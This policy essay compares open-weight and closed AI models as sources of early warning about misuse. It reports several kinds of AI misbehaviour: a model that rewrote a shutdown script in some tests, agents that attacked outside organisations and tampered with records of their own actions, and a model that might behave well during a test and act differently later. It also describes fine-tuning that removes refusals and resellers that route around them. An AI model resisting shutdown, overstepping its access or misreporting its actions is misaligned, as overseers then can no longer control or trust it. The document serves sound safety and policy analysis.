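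In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that basic laboratory skills take only weeks to learn, while the ability to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They think the simplest ways to misuse biology need only the basic skills. The trial gives this mixed support. More than half of the participants learned to grow cells, but few could complete the whole sequence, so combining the skills is evidently harder than learning each one separately.

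SecureBio reviewed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would substantially enable a chemical or biological catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety quotes SecureBio's conclusion as "very low but not negligible" for known weapons and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new ones. The review covered a closed model, so its conclusion doesn't automatically apply to an open-weight model with the same skills.

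Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was unlikely to replace the specialised experts needed for a new kind of weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post, agrees but adds that the conclusion may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic reported no outside check of it. The post also notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic training make known weapons. Greenblatt was writing about this level of ability. Anthropic treats the models this way as a precaution and hasn't shown that they can give such help, but an open-weight model of equal ability would test his estimate.

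Laboratory trials could partly replace warning shots, because they measure the danger without harming anyone. But they are slow. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and the results appeared six months later. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, so open-weight models as capable as those tested were probably arriving at about the same time as the results.

### Slow defences

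In software, a late warning can still be useful, because a browser maker can send users a repair within days. Dario Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered in January, explains why biology is different. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an EA Forum post, quotes him as saying that biological agents "spread rapidly on their own", while defenders have to detect the disease, vaccinate people and treat the sick. In June he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" those in hacking, according to The Free Press Journal's *Biological risks may soon follow*.

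AI could help develop a vaccine, but the Center for AI Safety expects many people would die in the meantime. COVID-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, first reached the public about eleven months after researchers published the virus's genome. A warning that came with the first outbreak would be too late to prevent a similar delay, and withdrawing a model wouldn't stop the disease from spreading.

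Some defences don't depend on a warning. Greenblatt thinks companies that make DNA to order could remove most of the risk from amateurs by screening orders better and checking who their customers are. This would work against users of both open and closed models, but it would stop working once AI can substantially help with research into new weapons. He also wants publishers of open weights to leave dangerous virology out of the training data, which he guesses would cut the risk to a half or a third.

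### Warnings before any attack

A provider may see suspicious work long before anyone could carry out an attack. If such work is more common than attacks, a provider's logs could move biology from the top row of the table towards the bottom. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of this kind, and Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence before.

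In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a reseller that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. Some of these scientists had links to military institutions. Another researcher in such a country exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a different virus. Filters on stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher had to use two weaker models, which Anthropic thinks gave only limited help.

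These are early warnings of a sort, since nobody had been harmed and Anthropic could tell the authorities about a research programme they might not have known of. But they are very hard to interpret. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim they meant harm. The same experiments can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. In two cases, both involving toxins, the filter let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to stop beginners from making known weapons. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in hostile countries, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

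The provider's view also has gaps. The reseller in the first case used a service that keeps no record of conversations. Anthropic's own filters were off for contractor chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse doesn't show that any contractor wanted a weapon, but the filters could not have flagged one who did. It also weakens Greenblatt's comparison, which assumes that closed models have good safeguards.

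Capable open-weight models would widen these gaps. After Claude refused some requests from the reseller's customers, the reseller began sending such requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator was back within days. The rare person planning an attack has the strongest reason to avoid providers and run a downloaded model.

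## Testing before the weights are published

A developer can't watch how people use a model they have downloaded, but before release it can learn how much the model would help an attacker by training and using it as an attacker would. If such tests were reliable, people could find out that a model was dangerous without waiting for a small disaster. OpenAI tried this in detail in 2025. In 2019 it had tried a different method, publishing a model in stages and watching what people did with it.

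### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version with 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. OpenAI hoped to see how people used and misused each version before it published a larger one. The delay also gave researchers time to study the risks and build programs that recognise machine-written text.

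When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found people discussing misuse in public forums, and it admitted it could not be aware of every threat. The clearest warning came from an experiment in which researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for several extremist ideologies. The delay had already lost much of its purpose in August, when two graduate students published their own replica of the full model.

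The method also had a basic weakness, since a small version can't show what only the large one can do.

### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for misuse

In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Other developers had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could do after removing the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before it was released (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

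They imagined a skilled group that could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. The work had four parts:

1. **Refusals.** They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Its general ability stayed about the same.
2. **Biology.** They trained it to search the web while reasoning, and gave it specialist questions to practise on. Some were laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes.
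3. **Hacking.** They trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. **Comparison.** They compared the result with three open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

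| Test | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols | Below o3 and human experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | Above the human expert baseline of 20%, below o3, about level with the open-weight models |
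| Solving problems in unpublished protocols | Below o3, clearly above the open-weight models |
| Four biology tests from SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Below o3, with little or no gain from the fine-tuning |
| Five simulated networks | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

The version that OpenAI released to the public scored zero on the written-answer test because it refused to answer. Someone who tested only that version, and not the fine-tuned one, would have missed knowledge that an attacker could uncover with a modest amount of further training.

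The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking. The original model already complied with every request, and its failures were mostly general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon. OpenAI also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group could afford that many attempts while privately searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

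SecureBio provided the main outside check. In its tests, the altered model performed about as well as o3, which was less reassuring than OpenAI's own finding that it mostly performed worse. But SecureBio ran the tests together with OpenAI, so they were not fully independent. METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang also commented on the work, and OpenAI still decided whether to release the model.

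The comparison with other open-weight models probably errs on the side of caution by overstating how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI did not put its competitors' models through the same malicious fine-tuning, which might have raised their scores too.

The comparison with o3 is less useful. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate the most help an attacker could get from the public version by jailbreaking it or splitting up harmful questions. If o3's safeguards work well, attackers get much less help than that, and a downloadable model somewhat weaker than o3 could still be the most helpful one they can use.

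OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss after concluding that the model might add a small amount of biological capability to what existing open-weight models provided. Unlike a warning shot, testing gave OpenAI some information about the danger without anyone being harmed. But the conclusion depended on which other open-weight models were already available.

### When small increases add up

Wallace and colleagues, like Bengio and colleagues, are concerned that small marginal risks could add up over successive releases.

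Suppose a biology test gives scores from 0 to 100, and experts agree that any model above 60 would give beginners dangerous help. The best open-weight model scores 40. Every developer follows the same rule and publishes a new model only if it scores no more than 3 points above the best one available. After six such releases, the best score is 58:

**40 + (6 × 3) = 58**

The seventh release brings it to 61. The releases have together crossed the danger line, though no developer broke the rule. At one release every six weeks, this takes 42 weeks. A fixed limit of 60 would have blocked the seventh release, whichever developer made it.

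Developers can reply that withholding a model changes little when an equal one is already public. If two models with a score of 61 are already downloadable, an attacker who can't get a third will use one of those. Withholding the third would deprive the world of its benefits and add almost no safety. For example, once a replica of GPT-2 was public, OpenAI's full model added little that a determined misuser couldn't already get.

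This reply is convincing when people can already download a comparable model, but weaker when a developer only expects one to appear soon. In the example, withholding the seventh model would have delayed the crossing until somebody else published a similar one, and even a six-week delay would have given defenders more time to prepare. If every developer publishes because it expects another to do so soon, none of them will stop, even if they would all prefer to.

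Models with equal scores may also differ in ways that matter to attackers. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, and how often it makes things up. If the third model in the example runs on a single cheap chip and the other two need a server, publishing it makes the same skill available to many more people.

### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for deciding which weights to release. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will now approve a model separately for its online service and for download. DeepSeek compares each candidate with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models, and places it in one of three tiers.

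| Tier | Ability compared with other models | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A "red-line analysis", measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
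| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, and approval by the committee |

The risk areas are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek assigns a separate tier in each, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model could therefore be L3 in cyberattacks even if it is unremarkable overall.

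A model's tier under DeepSeek's policy can depend on which tests are used. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat two of the strongest closed models on sale at finding software flaws, which might have put it in L3. But it trailed the best closed models on Epoch AI's broader hacking index, which would have put it in L2.

DeepSeek also requires tests without the filters that protect its online service, since testing only with them can understate a model's risk. In a recent case, DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, which co-wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, to test one of its models. ChinaTechNews reports that in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% of tests with them, the model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down.

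The policy partly addresses the objection about accumulating risk. DeepSeek's assessors must record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. In the example above, all seven releases would have been at least L2, so DeepSeek would have had to assess each against a fixed red line. The lowest tier, L1, still depends on what others publish. If another company released a model far beyond a red line, DeepSeek could treat anything weaker as L1, although it says it won't release any model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable.

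#### The safety margin

A red line marks an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. That framework also has "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Assessors judge how close a model comes to a red line by considering where people would use it, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. An L3 model qualifies for release only if the remaining risk is below the line by a sufficient margin and DeepSeek has documented this internally.

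DeepSeek doesn't say how large the margin must be. It relies on expert judgment, and ChinaTechNews notes that the company hasn't promised to publish the full analysis. In the example, with a red line at 60, a margin of 10 points would exclude any model above 50, while a margin of 2 would allow one at 58. Both would satisfy a policy that only requires a margin. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models need more cautious limits than closed ones because the developer can't add controls later, but this doesn't determine how large the margin should be.

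The ethics committee must have at least seven members. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from departments that include management, security and law, as well as product and operations. The committee may invite outside experts. DeepSeek separates the staff who assess models from those who manage releases, which helps protect the tests from commercial pressure, but people with a commercial interest still help make the final decision. By contrast, a sample safety framework from METR requires independent verification of high-stakes decisions.

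If the committee refuses a release, DeepSeek can delay it, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). For models it releases, DeepSeek will publish a summary of the test results and the reasons for its decision. Outsiders will have the weights, so they can check those results.

A model that DeepSeek withholds is more important for early warning, because withholding it would be evidence that a dangerous capability had arrived. The Chinese news site Guancha asks how much the company will disclose about such decisions. If DeepSeek quietly releases a weaker version instead, the public may never learn why.

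DeepSeek's commitment to the policy is also uncertain. Guancha noticed on 4 December that the document had disappeared from the company's website a day after it went up, and reported no reason. Copies still circulate. DeepSeek was earlier one of three companies to receive failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). 刘 (2026) observes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that nobody yet knows whether AI companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests.

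### Compulsory tests

A law could remove some of this uncertainty. Amodei has called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but most existing rules require less. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks, according to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, and governments have so far mostly enforced transparency instead of prescribing technical measures against weapons and hacking risks.

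The EU's AI Act comes closer to Amodei's proposal. It requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, even if they publish the weights. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter is meant for the most advanced models on the EU market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly leave out open models.

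Open-weight and closed models need different tests. An open-weight model needs to be tested mainly in the form an attacker could create, with its filters removed and its refusals trained away. A closed model needs to be tested both with its filters, because customers will use it that way, and without them, in case thieves take the weights or the model misbehaves inside the company.

A compulsory test just before release would have come too late for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which did its damage while OpenAI was testing it. The August 2025 version of METR's sample framework sets points throughout development at which a company must test a model. Testing at these points would be useful for publishers of open weights too, since they also run their models privately first.

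Even a shared test can give misleading comparisons if developers assume different attackers. OpenAI assumed a group with a budget of at least a million dollars. A developer that assumed a lone amateur with a thousand dollars would probably report a lower risk for the same model. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker before testing, including the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Regulators could require this without first deciding how much risk is acceptable.

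One practical objection is that tests as thorough as OpenAI's need specialists and a lot of computing power, which a small organisation adapting a speech model for its own language can't afford. Requiring tests only for models near the frontier in a dangerous area would solve most of this problem, and Tse and colleagues limit their framework in that way.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that most leading publishers of open weights are Chinese, and an American law can't make them test a model before they publish it. American companies might obey a ban on an untested model, but criminals could still download it. Compulsory testing of open weights therefore depends on the publisher's own government or on an agreement between governments. A closed provider that wants customers in a country has a stronger reason to follow that country's rules.

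### What tests can miss

A test that finds a danger is better evidence than one that finds nothing. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, Anthropic said that after extensive testing it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately well-funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could offer the model as a service and keep monitoring how people used it, but a developer that publishes weights after an equally unclear result can't reverse the decision.

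Tests before release may understate what a model can later do, because people go on improving it. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss fairly simple tools, and they cite research in which better software divided an attack among several AI agents and achieved more. Many of the model's hacking failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which later software might fix without changing the weights. The hacking exercises also included no previously unknown flaws in real software. A state could collect better training material and spend far more than the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined.

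The released model can also become less safe by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions might weaken its safeguards without noticing, and the developer's tests would no longer apply to the company's version. Even safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning have mostly failed when outsiders attacked them.

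A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Hostile fine-tuning gives some protection against this in tests of skill, because it rewards the model for performing well and makes it harder to hide what it can do. It gives much less protection in tests of what the model tends to do on its own, because the training changes those tendencies and makes the altered model a poor guide to the original. DeepSeek sensibly plans to measure skills and tendencies separately, but a model that recognises the shutdown test could still leave the script alone during the test and rewrite it later.

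Developers can't design tests for dangers that nobody has thought of. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for biology and hacking risks but not for self-improvement, because it considered the model far from dangerous in that area. This was a reasonable use of effort, but it relied on a judgment made before testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that people discovered only after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its publisher eventually withdrew it, but copies remained in circulation.

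Such dangers tend to appear when many people use a model for purposes its developer didn't expect. A developer can get some of this varied use before publishing the weights by first offering the model as a service, as Z.ai and Moonshot have done. This improves on GPT-2's staged release because people use the full model instead of a weaker version, and the developer can still withdraw it. Under DeepSeek's policy, a phased release should be considered in the L2 tier but isn't required.

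A longer stage of that kind would allow more reports of misuse to arrive, though a patient attacker can wait until the weights are published. GPT-2's stages lasted almost nine months in total, while Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks. Britain's cybersecurity agency took roughly two to three months to recognise and announce the rise in attacks in autumn 2026, so two weeks would probably reveal only the most obvious misuse.

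## What the cases have in common, and what measurements would decide the question

When tests before release miss a danger, someone has to notice it while people or agents are using the model. The cases from 2025 and 2026 show who noticed and how long it took.

### The cases side by side

In this table, the time to notice runs from the start of the event, or from the model's release, until somebody recognised a problem. The time to disclose runs from then until the public heard about it.

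| Case | Release | Who noticed first | Time to notice | Time to disclose | Response | Could anyone stop the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Closed service | Developer | Not published | About 2 months | Bans, better filters, private warnings | Yes, on Claude |
| Agents at OpenAI reach the internet, May 2026 | Internal use | Developer | Not published | 3 months | Training went on | Yes, but OpenAI didn't |
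| Claude models attack three organisations, from April 2026 | Internal tests | Developer | About 3 months | Days | Search of old records | Yes |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Internal use | Victim | Within 3 days | 3 days | Victim ended the break-in; OpenAI later shut the models down | Yes, but the last copy ran until 29 July |
| Four hacking groups, May to August 2026 | Mostly closed, some open-weight | Security company | Not published | Not published | Public report | Only on Claude |
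| China-linked campaign, October 2026 | Open-weight, plus an unidentified model | Security company | Not published | 12 days | Public report | No |
| Rise in UK attacks, autumn 2026 | Open-weight and resold closed models | Victims | 8 to 12 weeks, including disclosure | See left | Advice on basic security | Mostly not |
| Hacking skill of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Open-weight | Outside testers | 9 days | At once | Public assessments | No |
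| GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulations, 2026 | Closed, lent to AISI | Invited tester | Before release | Not published | Public report | Yes |

Developers noticed first in three of the seven real events. Outsiders noticed first in the other four, although a closed developer held records of the attack in at least two of them, the Hugging Face intrusion and the case of the four hacking groups.

Outsiders also tended to tell the public sooner, within days rather than months. In the two exceptions, OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of realising it, and Anthropic published the results of its search within days. The subject was already in the news by then, so neither company had much to gain from silence.

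Closed developers could shut down every model they controlled, while nobody could recall published weights. But OpenAI could have done this in May and June and let the work continue. A ban is also less final than a shutdown, since a reseller that Anthropic banned returned within days.

Nobody who had examined published weights gave the first warning in any of the seven events. Five of the events mainly involved closed models, which outsiders couldn't examine, so this is not a fair test of the method. The results for GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra show that examining a model can give a warning without anyone being harmed, whether testers download the model or get temporary access to it.

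### Why known incidents are a poor sample

This table is not a sound basis for calculating detection rates because it contains only events that somebody noticed and chose to publish, and both selection effects differ between open and closed models.

Suppose that 100 incidents involve closed models and 100 involve open-weight ones. Closed developers notice 60 of theirs but publish only 25% of those, so the public hears of 15. Victims and researchers notice 20 of the open-weight incidents and publish 90% of those, so the public hears of 18. The public totals are nearly equal, although closed developers noticed three times as many incidents. Someone who judged danger by these totals would wrongly conclude that open-weight models caused slightly more incidents.

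Recorded delays are misleading too, because they leave out incidents that nobody has noticed yet. Suppose people notice half of all incidents after one month and the other half after twelve. An analyst who looks after six months sees only the first half and reports an average delay of one month, when the true average is six and a half. For example, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes a Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Anyone who had compiled the table in August would have left that incident out.

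Companies can also limit what an investigation covers. According to Mission Local, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effectively it responded. The investigators disclosed this limit, but their report can't show whether OpenAI was slow to respond.

Ordinary crime statistics don't supply the missing data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI-generated scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but finds little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

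### Recording delays and discoverers

A useful record of an incident needs at least four dates: when the harmful activity began, when somebody noticed it, when investigators identified the model, and when the public was told. The Hugging Face attack began on 11 July. The company had noticed it by 13 July and disclosed it on 16 July, but nobody identified the models until 20 July. "Time to detection" was either about two days or nine, depending on whether detection includes finding the cause. Identifying the model should usually take less time when it is closed, because the developer has logs. If it doesn't, the logs are less useful than supporters of limited access believe.

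Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, want incident reports to include the times from breach to detection and from detection to repair, and any similar events that should have warned the developer. The last item would have revealed what OpenAI saw in May and June.

The record should also show whether the discoverer was a developer, hosting company, victim, researcher or government. If developers found 70% of incidents involving their closed models, that would support the argument for logs. But the percentage would cover only known incidents, and a developer could raise it by publishing more of its easy catches. Among incidents discovered by others, the share for which the developer already held the evidence is harder to manipulate. It measures the developer's missed chances to find these incidents, and the developer can't lower it by choosing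 what to announce.

Comparisons of open and closed models should also match incidents by type of attacker. State hackers who conceal their activity will take longer to find than amateurs, whatever model they use. If careful attackers prefer downloaded models, incidents with open weights will take longer to discover, partly because the attackers are more careful.

### Searching old logs

Anthropic's search in July 2026 found attacks that had been in its records for about three months. Regular searches by independent auditors would show how often this happens.

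Reading conversations at random wouldn't work well. If auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no missed incident, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000, by the statistical rule of three:

**3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%**

On a service with ten million sessions a day, that would still allow 10,000 missed incidents daily. Auditors would do better to search for known signs, such as the server addresses that CrowdStrike recovered or requests arriving faster than anyone can type. They could also look for activity that matches attacks victims have reported.

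Auditors can search only what the provider kept. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission is concerned that early signs of an incident are often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the provider learns of it, so it wants providers to collect such information continuously. But keeping more conversations would intrude on customers' privacy, and some businesses pay for a service that keeps none. One compromise is to let software search the records and show auditors only the sessions it flags.

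Auditors could do the same at companies that host open-weight models, but not for models run on private machines. An audit of the hosts that found nothing would therefore be weak evidence about the most careful attackers.

### Planting test cases

Another way to avoid the selection problem is to stage a known number of incidents. Authorised testers could open ordinary accounts with closed providers and with hosts of open-weight models, then use those accounts to attack their own computers. One senior person at each company would know about the exercise, but the monitoring staff wouldn't.

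Suppose testers run 50 staged campaigns on closed services and 50 on hosted open-weight models. The closed providers catch 30 and the hosts catch 10.

| | Campaigns | Caught | Share | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed providers | 50 | 30 | 60% | 46 to 74% |
| Open-weight hosts | 50 | 10 | 20% | 9 to 31% |

The ranges don't overlap, so even this fairly small trial would be enough to show that closed providers were better at noticing. It would also measure the hours from the first request to the ban, which Anthropic didn't publish for the espionage campaign.

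The method can also cover some private use. Testers could use a downloaded model on their own hardware to attack organisations that have agreed to take part, then ask the defenders whether they noticed an attack and could identify the model. To test warning of loss of control, a developer could plant records of a misbehaving agent among its internal tests and time its staff's reaction. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff received a real alert of this kind and let the test continue, so the exercise should measure how staff respond to an alert as well as whether they receive one.

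Staged attacks would probably resemble attacks the testers already know about, and providers would learn to recognise them. The results would therefore be a better guide to familiar misuse than to new kinds.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody saw

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then making a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. Researchers can also use this method, called capture-recapture, with two lists of incidents.

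Suppose providers find 40 incidents in a year, victims find 30, and 6 appear on both lists. Providers found 6 of the victims' 30, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all incidents, their 40 imply a total of 200:

**total ≈ (40 × 30) ÷ 6 = 200**

Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 6 = 64 different incidents. About 136 would have escaped both providers and victims.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 4 shared incidents the total would be 300, and with 9 it would be 133. It also assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is doubtful, because a noisy attack is easier for everyone to notice. The same lists could come from a much larger number of incidents:

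| | Incidents | Found by providers | Found by victims | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Quiet | 600 | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| Total | 620 | 40 | 30 | 6 |

Here providers and victims each find half of the noisy incidents, but providers find only one in 20 of the quiet ones and victims only one in 30. The formula still gives 200, less than a third of the true number. The estimate is also too low if providers tell victims about attacks, as Anthropic did in 2025, and the victims then report them as their own discoveries.

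Dependence can also push the estimate too high. If a provider bans an attacker before the break-in, no victim can report the incident. Suppose early bans removed three of the six shared incidents from the victims' list. That list would then have 27 incidents and the overlap would be 3, so the formula would give 360.

Analysts can reduce these errors by examining noisy and quiet attacks separately. A third list, such as attacks found by researchers, would help them check whether the first two are independent. Providers have no list of attacks that use models on private machines, but victims' reports and records of attacks on decoy servers might serve instead.

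Someone must also be able to tell when two entries describe the same attack. Anthropic published no victims' names in 2025, so outsiders couldn't match its findings with victims' reports. A government office that received both in confidence could match them and publish only the totals.

### Harm before and after an open-weight equal

None of this shows whether open release causes more harm. Analysts could test that by comparing attacks before and after an open-weight model matches a closed one. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, and Britain's cybersecurity agency saw a marked rise in attacks from September. The timing suggests a link, but ARTEX had already appeared that summer, and the FBI found DeepSeek's models, not Z.ai's, most often on servers that attackers controlled.

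A comparison group would help separate these causes. Suppose attacks exploiting recently patched software flaws rise from 50 a month to 90 after the release, while attacks using stolen passwords, for which the new model offers little help, rise from 200 to 260, or by 30%. If the first kind had also grown by 30%, there would have been 65 a month, so the release might account for the other 25.

An open-weight release might account for none of the rise in reported attacks. Another tool could have appeared in the same month, or publicity could have led more victims to report attacks. Analysts would need to repeat the comparison for several releases and check whether the rise consistently starts after the weights come out. A rise that began months earlier would suggest misuse of an equally capable closed model, or an unrelated cause.

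### What should change each side's mind

Supporters of limited access should give up the argument from logs if closed providers catch planted campaigns no more often and no sooner than hosts of open-weight models. They should also reconsider it if audits show that providers usually held the evidence of attacks that others discovered. The 2026 cases already suggest this for dangers inside the companies. Neither result would refute the argument for being able to switch a model off, which concerns stopping a danger rather than noticing it.

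Those who expect many examiners to give earlier warning should change their minds if, over several releases, people with the weights report few serious dangers that closed developers or invited testers hadn't already made public. Confirming known dangers is useful science, but it doesn't give earlier warning. If examiners regularly found new dangers first, as they did with weaknesses in safeguards against fine-tuning, supporters of limited access would have to explain why the world should do without these examiners.

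Alexander's foreshock argument needs a different test. Small harms would have failed to prompt the action he expects if attacks with open-weight models did billions of dollars of damage, investigators publicly traced the attacks to those models, and governments still had not changed the rules on publishing weights a year later. The attacks of autumn 2026 are too recent to settle this.

Each side should write down its thresholds before the results come in. Otherwise people can decide afterwards that whatever happened doesn't count, which is Gwern's complaint about warning shots.

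### What existing law will record

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, is meant to produce evidence for later policy. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act separately requires serious incidents to be reported.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force; the Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
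| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, under a voluntary code | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Internal models | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
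| Open-weight developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts lives at imminent risk. But their definition of a reportable incident is narrow. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a public database, lists four kinds:

- access to, tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage;
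- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get past its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's amended act, contained in State Senate bill *S. 8828*, uses the same definition. The first three kinds require actual harm, so they exclude most events that would count as early warnings. The fourth could include a warning shot, but a developer may have to investigate before it knows whether an event meets all the conditions. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information.

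On 10 August a California official told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" of the state's AI law, Mission Local reports. Sixteen days later, the outside investigators described how the agents had tampered with records of their own actions. Lawyers could argue over whether fooling a test's scorer counts as deceiving the developer, but the state had judged the case before this evidence was public. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either.

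#### Internal models

Both state laws cover incidents with models that a company uses only internally, and incident reports must include whether such use was involved. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Such reporting could alert officials to a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to assess less if a law requires them to report assessments without setting minimum standards for those assessments.

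The EU's position is less clear. The safety chapter of its code of practice is meant for advanced models on the EU market, and a model that a company never releases may not count as being on the market. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't resolve this, because it covers only high-risk AI systems, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

#### Open-weight developers

California's threshold depends on the computing power used in training, and its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model. Publishing the weights therefore doesn't exempt a developer. Tse and colleagues say that the EU's incident duties also apply to openly licensed models with systemic risk. But the state laws wouldn't cover a capable model trained with less computing power, and enforcing them against a company based in China would be difficult.

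More seriously, the duty to report begins only when the developer learns of an incident, and a developer that publishes its weights may never hear of one that occurs on a private machine. New York's governor acknowledged part of this problem when signing the original act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes an agreement that would let developers describe the limits of their knowledge when an unaffiliated party had modified the model. The reporting section of the amended act omits this wording.

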